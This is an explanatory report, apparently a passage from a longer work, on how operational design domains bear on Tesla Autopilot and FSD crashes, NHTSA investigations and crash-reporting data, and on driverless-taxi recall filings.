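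Limiting Autopilot to certain road types would not have helped, since these crashes happened on the roads it was meant for. PAS 1883 lists special vehicles such as ambulances and police cars. Excluding emergency scenes would barely inconvenience drivers, because they rarely meet one. But the drivers in these crashes didn't react, so the car itself would have to recognise the scene. That is more promising than recognising a pedestrian's dark coat, because flashing lights are designed to attract attention from far away. A car might detect the lights and hand back control well before it could tell that a fire truck was blocking its lane.

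### Sorting 956 crashes

The later review came in two batches. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied onboard video, event recorders and data logs. For another 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA published these counts in April 2024:

| Category | 2018 to Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
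|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal collision with something in the car's path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: could not be determined | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
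| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

Without the three excluded categories, 579 crashes remain. NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), counts only 467, the sum of the first three rows. It omits the "other" crashes and those involving Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, which had its own recall in February 2023 over its behaviour at intersections. Losses of control make up 25% of the 579 crashes and 31% of the 467, while frontal collisions make up 36% and 45%.

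In a low-traction crash, the car was typically on a wet road with Autosteer on when its tyres lost grip, and it left the lane almost at once. The ODD accounts for these crashes best. Road surface is a standard attribute, and NHTSA describes such use as outside Tesla's recommendations, so by the test used here the car was already outside a declared limit. But perception had little to do with the outcome, because the car could have detected every object on the road and still slid into a barrier. Enforcing the limit literally would also make the feature unavailable for much of the year in many places, since it would have to shut off on every wet road.

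The frontal collisions share no such condition. NHTSA describes them as cases in which the driver was disengaged and the car encountered an object or event that Autopilot could not detect and respond to. An ODD entry could address this performance limit only where the dangerous objects are concentrated on one type of road or in one kind of weather.

A road-type limit would have excluded some of these crashes, such as the one involving the crossing truck at Warrenton. It would very probably also have excluded another of NHTSA's examples, from March 2023 in North Carolina, in which a Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus, because school buses don't drop children off on motorways. It would not have excluded any of the 16 emergency and roadworks crashes, which all happened on the permitted type of road. NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of the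 211 frontal collisions by road type, so nobody outside the agency can count how many a road-type limit would have excluded.

Most of the hazards were in view for some time. In 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time in view before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
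| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a slightly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA uses these numbers as evidence about drivers, but they are also evidence about the car. In more than half the measured crashes, the hazard was visible to a person for at least five seconds and the car still hit it. Fog, heavy rain or a blind bend would have shortened that time, so poor visibility, which an ODD describes well, cannot be the main explanation for those crashes.

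In the 111 accidental switch-offs, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer but left ACC running. The car kept its speed while nobody steered, and in 43 of the 55 cases studied in detail it crashed less than five seconds later. Drivers did not realise which functions were still on, a problem that neither a list of road and weather conditions nor better sensors would have identified.

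### What share would an ODD have flagged?

When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in 2022, it reported on 191 crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or insufficient evidence. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the primary factor appeared to be that the car was operating in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on roads other than limited-access highways or in rain, snow or ice. In about half of the 106, the primary factor was the driver's inadequate response.

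This quarter and the 25% to 31% for low-traction crashes measure different things. The 2022 figure combines road type, traction and visibility, while the 2024 figure covers traction alone and counts any crash on the wrong type of road among the frontal collisions.

The 2022 figure could be too low because NHTSA gave each crash only one primary factor. If a distracted driver hit a crossing truck on a rural highway, the crash might count under driver response even though the manual ruled out the road. The figure could also be too high because Tesla's warnings were so broad that a crash could match a warning unrelated to its cause. NHTSA also chose the 191 crashes because they had enough data and seemed typical of wider patterns, so they were not a random sample.

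In the table's 2024 figures, the low-traction share of crashes in the three main categories rose from 21% in the first batch to 43% in the second, while the share of frontal collisions fell from 57% to 31%. Software changes may explain some of this, but a more likely reason is that the two batches reached NHTSA by different routes and with different evidence. If so, the low-traction share depends as much on how crash reports are collected as on how crashes happen.

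Tesla's data are also skewed towards certain kinds of crash. Most of the automatic reports it receives come from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, and according to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send a report. The agency found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had never reported to the company.

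Entries for road type and surface would have flagged a substantial minority of these crashes, but the data don't support a much more precise estimate. The case for the ODD is weaker for fatal crashes. Of the 13 in the three main categories, the road-surface entry covers none and the road-type entry covers at least one.

### The defect and the recall

When NHTSA opened the investigation, it said it would assess Autopilot's ODD, its object and event detection and response (OEDR), and how it kept drivers engaged. The defect it eventually found concerned driver engagement. Autopilot combined a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities", and the mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

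A comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems supported the finding, and NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved. The agency also objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control.

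NHTSA took the limits of the car's perception as given and considered whether the driver was able to make up for them. That approach is reasonable for a Level 2 system, and it probably made the case easier to establish, since NHTSA did not have to prove that a better camera or classifier would have detected each obstacle. As a result, however, the largest federal review of Autopilot crashes contains no public account of why the cars failed to react in 211 frontal collisions.

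Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla then on American roads. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to text quoted by Teslarati, included more prominent alerts, simpler ways of switching Autosteer on and off, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, although the NTSB had asked after the Williston crash for a system that would not run there.

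On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, all in the same three categories, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. The scope includes use "in environments the system is not designed for", so the ODD is formally part of the investigation this time.

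In its own tests with a camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test was narrow, but the result matters because a driver can cover the cabin camera with a piece of tape.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Over-the-air updates make this unusually high completion rate possible, but the rate measures only how many cars have the new software. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion on whether the software works.

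### What a crash report contains

NHTSA learned of many of the later crashes through its Standing General Order, which since June 2021 has required named companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (ADS). Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a Level 2 crash must be reported if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The reporting threshold for ADS crashes is lower.

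The data files have a "Within ODD?" field, which should make them ideal for this subject. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields as they stood before the order's most recent amendment. The Tempe crash happened three years too early to be reported under the order, but investigators established enough facts to fill in the main fields.

| Field | Permitted values, shortened | Entry for the Tempe crash |
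|---|---|---|
| Roadway type | Freeway, street, intersection, rural road and others | Street |
| Surface | Dry, wet, snow or ice | Dry |
| Road condition | Nothing unusual, traffic incident, work zone, missing or degraded markings | Nothing unusual |
| Lighting | Daylight, dawn or dusk, dark with or without street lights | Dark, with street lights |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, rain, snow, fog or smoke, severe wind | Clear |
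| Crash with | Type of vehicle, person or object | Pedestrian |
| Other party's movement | Stopped, turning, crossing and others | Crossing the road |
| Within ODD? | Yes, no, unknown | Yes |

Every entry is accurate, and together they describe an ordinary nighttime collision with a pedestrian. The form has no coded fields for the label that kept changing, the discarded tracking history or the one-second delay in braking. It also has none for whether or when the sensors detected the obstacle, or for what the obstacle looked like. A company could describe these things only in the written narrative, which is limited to 4,000 characters.

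Another weakness of the ODD field is that each company decides its own answer. The answer is most meaningful for an ADS with precise limits. Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, so it is hard to know what a "yes" or "no" from Tesla would mean.

In practice the public can't read Tesla's answer. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, the ODD status and the narrative. NHTSA then withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a redaction doesn't mean the agency has accepted it. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports and redacts the ODD field on virtually all of them. Tesla also redacts 99.9% of its narratives, while Ford, GM, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. Electrek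 is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, but anyone can check the count in the public files. By that count, the public can't see the ODD status in at least roughly 85% of Level 2 reports.

Tesla has shown that it can disclose more. In May 2026 it released the narratives of all 17 crashes it had reported for its robotaxis, which count as ADS. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

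Electrek's reporters match the unredacted place, month, time and speed in Level 2 crash reports against local news. They have linked nine fatal crashes to these reports that police and press had described without mentioning driver assistance. One killed a 64-year-old woman whose Model Y left Interstate 35 near Pattonsburg, Missouri, on an April afternoon in 2025 and struck a guardrail. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, found that Tesla had reported a speed of 73 mph and driver assistance in use, and had redacted the narrative and the ODD status. An interstate in mid-afternoon is presumably inside any reasonable ODD for Autopilot, but the coded fields don't show why the car left the road.

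In two other crashes on the list, in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, the Tesla was the stationary vehicle. Each was a Model 3, with driver assistance reported as engaged, that was standing in a motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and its driver died. The cars may have stopped because the driver had become unresponsive or because they detected an obstacle that was not there. The public data fit both explanations, which call for different remedies.

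Tesla's 85% share does not show that its cars crash more often than others. Teslas report many crashes automatically, while some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA also does not collect the number of miles driven with each system on, and it warns against treating the reports as statistically representative.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

Statisticians have tried to work around the missing mileage by comparing crashes with other crashes. The best-known attempt, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), by Abdel-Aty and Ding, used data on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with an ADS or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In a matched case-control design, researchers pair each case with controls that resemble it in chosen respects, then look for differences in the rest. Abdel-Aty and Ding concluded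 that ADS vehicles were less likely to crash than human drivers in most similar situations. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when they estimated the odds of a crash to be 5.25 times as high for an ADS as for a human driver, and turning, when the odds were 1.98 times as high.

If the first exception is real, it matters a good deal here, because low ambient light is a standard ODD attribute and a developer could keep its cars off the road at those hours. But the ratio can be large even when dusk is no more dangerous for the machine than for a person. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dusk, and an automated fleet covering the same miles at the same hours has 24, also with 5 at dusk. The fleet's odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5 to 19, against 5 to 95 for the human drivers, which gives a ratio of 5. In this example, the fleet is as safe as people at dusk and five times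 safer the rest of the time. The ratio would also rise if the fleet drove more at dusk.

Reporting rules also make the comparison harder, because until June 2025 companies had to report every ADS crash, including minor scrapes that human drivers often settle without calling the police. Robotaxis also operate in cities, where they make more turns. The study is therefore more useful as a list of conditions worth testing than as a measurement of risk.

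Newer work on driverless taxis avoids the first of these problems by using mileage. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. This is some evidence against the idea that automated vehicles are generally worse at turning, although the researchers work for Waymo and not every intersection crash involves a turn.

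Even a perfect study of these databases would tend to explain crashes in the terms an ODD uses, because the reporting form uses the same terms. Researchers can find an effect of dusk because companies must record the lighting, but they could not find an effect of dark clothing, an unfamiliar trailer or a confidence threshold for braking, however strong, because nobody codes those things.

Some critics want NHTSA to publish more. Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewing the reporting order but objected that companies can still withhold the ODD status and the narrative. A Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims prompted Senator Edward Markey to write to the agency in June 2026, complaining of "dangerous gaps" in its data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). By then NHTSA had decided to keep the order in its current form and seek a three-year extension, arguing that the reports give it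 enough information to decide which crashes to investigate further (NHTSA, *Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026). A short form may well be sufficient for that purpose, since NHTSA, unlike outside researchers, can read the redacted fields and demand a car's logs and video.

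## Worn lane lines, glare and fog: conditions that are named but not measured

The federal crash form has one code for missing or degraded lane markings and another for fog or smoke, but no field for how faded the paint was or how far a camera could see. Descriptions of an operational design domain (ODD) often omit these measurements too. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot followed the wrong lane lines into a barrier in Mountain View, California, on the kind of road the system was meant for. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and dust. An ODD can name all of these conditions, but Tesla does not appear to have set a measurable limit for any of them.

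### Ten seconds on US-101

At 9:27 a.m. on March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US-101 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and Autosteer on. The lane to its left was about to split off as an exit. A gore, the paved wedge where no one is supposed to drive, separated the exit lane from the main road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left into the gore and, at about 71 mph, hit a crash attenuator at the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

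Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, gives this sequence from the data the NTSB recovered:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Car follows another vehicle about 83 feet ahead, with the cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | Autosteer steers left towards the gore, about 560 feet from the attenuator |
| About 5 | Car loses the lane lines and starts following lines to the left |
| 3.9 | Car no longer detects a vehicle ahead and speeds up from 61.9 mph |
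| About 3.5 | Car finds a "high-confidence" line on its right and tracks both edges of the gore |
| 0 | Impact at 70.8 mph |

Autosteer turned the wheel almost a second before the car stopped detecting the lane lines, so losing them may not explain the first movement. The times are approximate, though, and the software could already have been following a line it had misidentified as the correct one.

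The last 3.5 seconds are a problem for anyone writing an ODD limit, because by then the car was tracking two lines, each 8 inches wide, and was nearly centred between them. If a rule had allowed Autosteer to run only while the car could detect lane lines with high confidence, the car would have broken it for about a second and a half, then complied again while heading straight for the barrier.

### Paint, sunlight or the car ahead

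NTSB staff could not determine exactly why the car steered left. Wagman, citing the Associated Press, reports that staff thought the cause was probably a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras, and the vehicle ahead. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that no video survived the damage to the car's computer. The missing images would have been the best evidence, as with the bright sky at Williston.

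Earlier trips narrow down the cause a little. The driver's family told investigators that the car had often steered towards the same gore and that he had needed to correct it. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) describes one such event from the car's stored data. At 9:31 a.m. on February 27, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the gore, and a small correction followed two seconds later. The driver had his hands on the wheel that time.

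If the car did this repeatedly, the cause is more likely to be something fixed about the place, such as worn paint or the layout of the split, than the vehicle ahead on March 23. It could still be the sun, because he drove this stretch on his way to work and the sun was broadly in front of the car on both mornings.

The crash happened on US-101, a freeway, so the car was within Autopilot's road-type limit. The other limit it may have breached concerns lane markings. Tesla had told NHTSA that Autopilot was for divided highways with clear lane markings, and the NTSB lists "clear roadway markings" as an example of an ODD condition. But no one had defined "clear", and PAS 1883 has no measure of wear. The crash therefore gets the third answer on the test used here, because an attribute names the condition but nobody can say whether the car was within the limit.

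News reports sounded more definite than the NTSB, which used the phrase "system limitations". AP's *NTSB* (2020) reported that the system "was operating under conditions it couldn't handle". That fairly describes what happened, but it is easy to misread as a finding that the car had left its operational design domain (ODD).

A developer could set a minimum daylight contrast between the painted line and the pavement. That might have kept Autosteer off this stretch if the paint was the problem, but it would not have addressed the second pair of lines, which the car detected easily. No entry in the published lists describes a place where good markings lead somewhere a car should not go.

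### The barrier ahead

The car gave no collision warning, and its automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not activate. The Almanac reported the board's finding that the collision-avoidance system was not designed to detect a crash attenuator, and that NHTSA did not require it to. This weakness was separate from the steering error, and clearer lane lines would not have fixed it. An ODD that excluded roads with crash barriers would exclude nearly every freeway.

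ACC made the impact worse by accelerating the Tesla from 61.9 to 70.8 mph, which added about 30% to its kinetic energy. ACC can have a similar effect in a cut-out like the one at Culver City, where the vehicle ahead left the lane, although here the Tesla itself left the lane.

Tesla updated the software afterwards. According to Wagman, one update improved recognition of faded lane markings, and another made the hands-off-wheel alert come earlier in certain situations, including when the car could detect neither a valid lane line nor a vehicle ahead. At Mountain View, both were missing for only about 0.4 seconds, going by the approximate times. Two other triggers fit the crash better. One was an "unusual" lane line, and the other was the car no longer recognising a lane, which brought an earlier audible warning. That warning might have sounded five seconds before impact.

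Tesla also added a camera-based function that brakes for certain unknown objects, with up to 2.5 seconds' warning. At Mountain View, a full 2.5-second warning would have come about 250 feet from the attenuator. In theory, that is enough room to stop, since a car at 65 mph needs roughly 160 feet under full braking. However, the function is mainly meant to warn the driver and soften the impact, and it is unclear how often it achieves the maximum warning time.

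### What the board wanted NHTSA to assess

The NTSB's probable cause for the Mountain View crash starts with Autopilot steering the car into the gore area "due to system limitations", whereas in most Level 2 crashes it starts with the driver. The board listed the driver's failure to respond second and attributed it to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, likely from a game on his phone. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement as a contributing factor.

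The board treated the severity of his injuries separately. Another car had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, but the highway patrol had not reported the damage, and California's transportation department was slow to repair such equipment. Investigators said the driver would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

The NTSB named seven safety issues, including "risk assessment pertaining to operational design domain". It mainly criticized NHTSA. In the 2021 letter that repeats its conclusions, the NTSB says NHTSA failed in its investigation after Williston to look thoroughly at how far drivers misused Autopilot, or at the foreseeable consequences of letting them use it outside its ODD. The NTSB also concluded that NHTSA was compromising safety by not making sure manufacturers restricted Level 2 systems to their ODDs.

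NHTSA (2020) replied that checking such restrictions would be "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology. It pointed out that operating conditions include speed, road type, weather, lighting, traffic and the state of the road. Manufacturers' systems differ widely and can change with an overnight update. Federal safety standards must be objective and practicable, and the agency saw no practical way to write one verification method for every system and condition. It also saw no grounds at the time for a defect investigation of Autopilot, though it opened one 14 months later.

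The NTSB had a point about road type, which is easy to check. It observed that Level 2 cars can already identify the type of road they are on, and a regulator could test whether the system refuses to engage on the wrong one. NHTSA's objection is much stronger for weather, lighting and lane markings, because someone would first have to decide what to measure. The Mountain View crash happened on the right type of road, so a road-type check would not have kept the system from engaging.

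### Where the sun was

PAS 1883 provides measures for the sun's elevation and position, so it seems to cover sunlight better than lane paint. However, the crash at Mountain View shows that these measures leave out a lot.

The rule discussed earlier, against driving with the sun lower than 20 degrees, would have allowed the trip, because the sun was about 26 degrees above the horizon at 9:27 that morning. The rule would have forbidden the trip at 8:00, when the sun was at about 10 degrees.

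For a camera, the angle between the sun and the centre of its view matters more. If the camera is level, the cosine of that angle is the cosine of the sun's elevation multiplied by the cosine of the difference in compass direction. At 9:27 the sun's compass bearing was about 111 degrees, 24 degrees from that of a camera pointing southeast (135 degrees). That gives cos 26° × cos 24° = 0.82, or an angle of about 35 degrees. The table gives the angles for other directions and for 8:00.

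| Camera pointing | 8:00 a.m., sun 10° high: rule forbids driving | 9:27 a.m., sun 26° high: rule allows driving |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 40° | 35° |
| South | 84° | 72° |
| Northwest | 140° | 145° |

US-101 is signed as southbound here but runs roughly southeast, so the first row is closest to the Tesla's situation. The rule would have stopped a car on that heading at 8:00 but let it drive at 9:27, when the sun was slightly nearer the centre of the picture. On a more easterly heading, the sun would have been about equally far from the centre at both times. The rule would also have stopped all cars going the other way at 8:00, even though the sun was well behind them.

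A developer could set a better limit by using this angle instead of elevation, but it still would not determine whether the camera could see. At 35 degrees the sun may be outside the picture, but dust on the windscreen can scatter its light across the image. Smooth pavement can reflect enough sun to hide worn white paint. A cloud or a bridge can remove the glare within a second, and cameras with different exposure controls will handle the same light differently.

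Fog limits have a similar problem, even when they are given in metres. If 5% of a beam of light is left after 200 metres, an object 100 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast with the background. That may be plenty for a camera to pick out a dark truck. In the same fog, under the same ODD entry, a grey car that starts with a quarter of the truck's contrast ends up with less than 6% of what the truck started with, and the camera may not pick it out.

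### From four FSD crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla with the system on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

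When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation had grown to cover an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The headline is a bit strong, since NHTSA can also close an engineering analysis without a recall.

In 2024 the alleged defect was a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was that one function, which Tesla calls degradation detection, failed to detect that the system's own view had deteriorated and to warn the driver.

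Tesla developed this function in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It is a form of runtime monitoring, in which the system checks its own condition during the drive. It must detect when the cameras no longer give a usable picture and warn the driver early enough to take over. At 60 mph a car covers about 134 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs five seconds' notice must be warned at least that far before the hazard, which is earlier than the moment the picture goes white.

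NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which the system had failed to detect that its view was impaired or had warned too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

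Tesla began work on an update to degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, since an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA does not say whether Tesla ruled out any benefit in the other six crashes or could not tell.

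The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in fog or glare, so the count can't be converted to a crash rate.

### Visibility defined by what the system can do

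In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on July 2, 2026, the definition of "reduced visibility conditions" covers circumstances the vehicle "cannot clear", such as particles in the air or light sources, that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The definition gives no distances or light levels.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility avoids the trouble with fog and sun angles because it depends on whether FSD can classify everything around it, whatever a person at the roadside would think. A thin haze can therefore count as reduced visibility, and thick fog may not. The definition applies to each camera and software version without anyone having to choose a number.

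NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility would be close to useless as an ODD limit. Nobody could check it against a weather forecast before setting off. During the drive, the car could comply only by detecting its own failures to classify things, and NHTSA suspects that FSD does not detect them. The agency can use the definition because it is reviewing crashes that have already happened. It counts a crash if the car detected reduced visibility, someone identified it afterwards, or a consumer alleged it.

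A footnote sets apart "general rain and darkness" because wipers and headlights may deal with them. The distinction depends on whether the car has a remedy, and some remedies are only partial. Headlights reach a limited distance, and both of the Ford crashes in early 2024 happened at night. According to the same footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera, yet glare is one of the three conditions under investigation. Whether glare counts will therefore depend on how well the camera compensates for it.

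In Request 7, NHTSA asks Tesla which visibility conditions may weaken FSD's ability to find a path, which ones FSD recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise at all. For conditions that lead to a handover, NHTSA also asks for the time from when the obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from recognition to the alert and the disengagement.

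The software cannot count the times it misses fog or glare on the road, but engineers can replay recorded video that people have labelled as foggy or dazzling and count the misses. Request 15 asks for those counts for two versions of the function, and for the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data used to train and test them. These numbers can only be as accurate as the labels, and Tesla has already described its labelling as limited.

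Request 8 is the closest NHTSA comes to seeking the missing ODD limits. It asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the fog density or visibility range if Tesla knows it. With these figures, an ODD could set usable limits for conditions it now only names. For example, suppose the cameras could classify a stopped car at up to 60 metres in fog of a certain density. Under full braking, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 64 metres from 75 mph, so the ODD could allow 45 mph in that fog but not 75 mph.

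### Quieter alerts and a missing radar

Some of the requests concern how readily FSD warns the driver. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. NHTSA has not said that they did. The same trade-off between false and missed detections led Ford to have its ACC ignore stopped vehicles at motorway speeds. Frequent alerts are also a problem because a driver who gets a degraded-visibility alert every sunny morning will soon stop reading it.

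NHTSA also asks for emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency has not published the document or found that removing radar caused any of the crashes.

Radar could plausibly have helped in some of these crashes, because its signals pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Car radar tracks moving vehicles ahead well but has trouble with stationary ones. In some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, but whether those vehicles were moving is not public.

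In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of using camera data that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. The July letter asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the method would have improved detection. Even if the method works as described, it addresses glare, not fog or dust.

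### What Tesla has declared

The letter also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Several directly concern the declared domain. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and is not limited to specific conditions.

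Taken literally, these statements put all nine crashes inside the declared domain, but they are social media posts, not a specification. NHTSA has separately asked for everything Tesla tells drivers about FSD's limits in poor visibility. The crashes still get the third answer on the test because PAS 1883 has a measure for fog and dust, which Tesla does not appear to have used, and no measure for glare.

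Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on August 12, 2026. A week before that, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting, the individual crashes and false detections. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to September 23. The requests about detection distances and unrecognisable conditions were still due on August 12.

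Neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public as of early December 2026. Tesla can ask the agency to treat any answer as confidential business information, so NHTSA may learn how far FSD can see in fog without drivers ever finding out.

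## Driverless taxis: what recall filings and company reports disclose

Tesla owners decide whether to use Full Self-Driving in fog, but a driverless-taxi company decides whether its cars operate in it. California requires the company to specify an ODD when it applies for a permit, and the company's maps and software keep the cars within it. The cars also have no driver whose inattention could contribute to a crash. Driverless taxis therefore offer the clearest test of whether a company could have identified a danger in its ODD.

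The evidence about causes is weaker because, for most driverless-taxi crashes, the only public account of the cause is the company's own, usually in a recall report to NHTSA. By contrast, after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the NTSB did its own analysis of the car's log. The standard recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in the filings discussed here, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox left it blank or entered "NR", for "not reported", and put any explanation in the description of the defect.

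Avride, which still tests with an operator on board, did fill in the cause field when it recalled 223 cars over unsafe lane changes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) restates the behaviour without explaining it, giving the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence".

### A bus that bends and a pickup going backwards

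On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

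The car detected the rear of the bus, which was in view. The fault is almost the reverse of the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Cruise's software relied on an outdated assumption about a part of the bus it could no longer detect.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a different prediction problem in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle that left the pickup partly in the next lane. A Waymo taxi came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the company's system "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle", but does not state what motion it predicted. The software may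 have predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing, but this is a guess.

Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which is probably true, but two of its cars hit the same pickup within minutes. A second human driver might well have avoided it. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way, so even a rare situation can cause several crashes.

### Poles, chains and gates

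On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo taxi was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions under which this could happen:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
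- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the system detected the pole but misjudged the harm of hitting it. Driving software needs some estimate of this kind so that the car does not stop for every plastic bag. The map was also at fault because it lacked the hard edge that Waymo's specifications call for beside poles.

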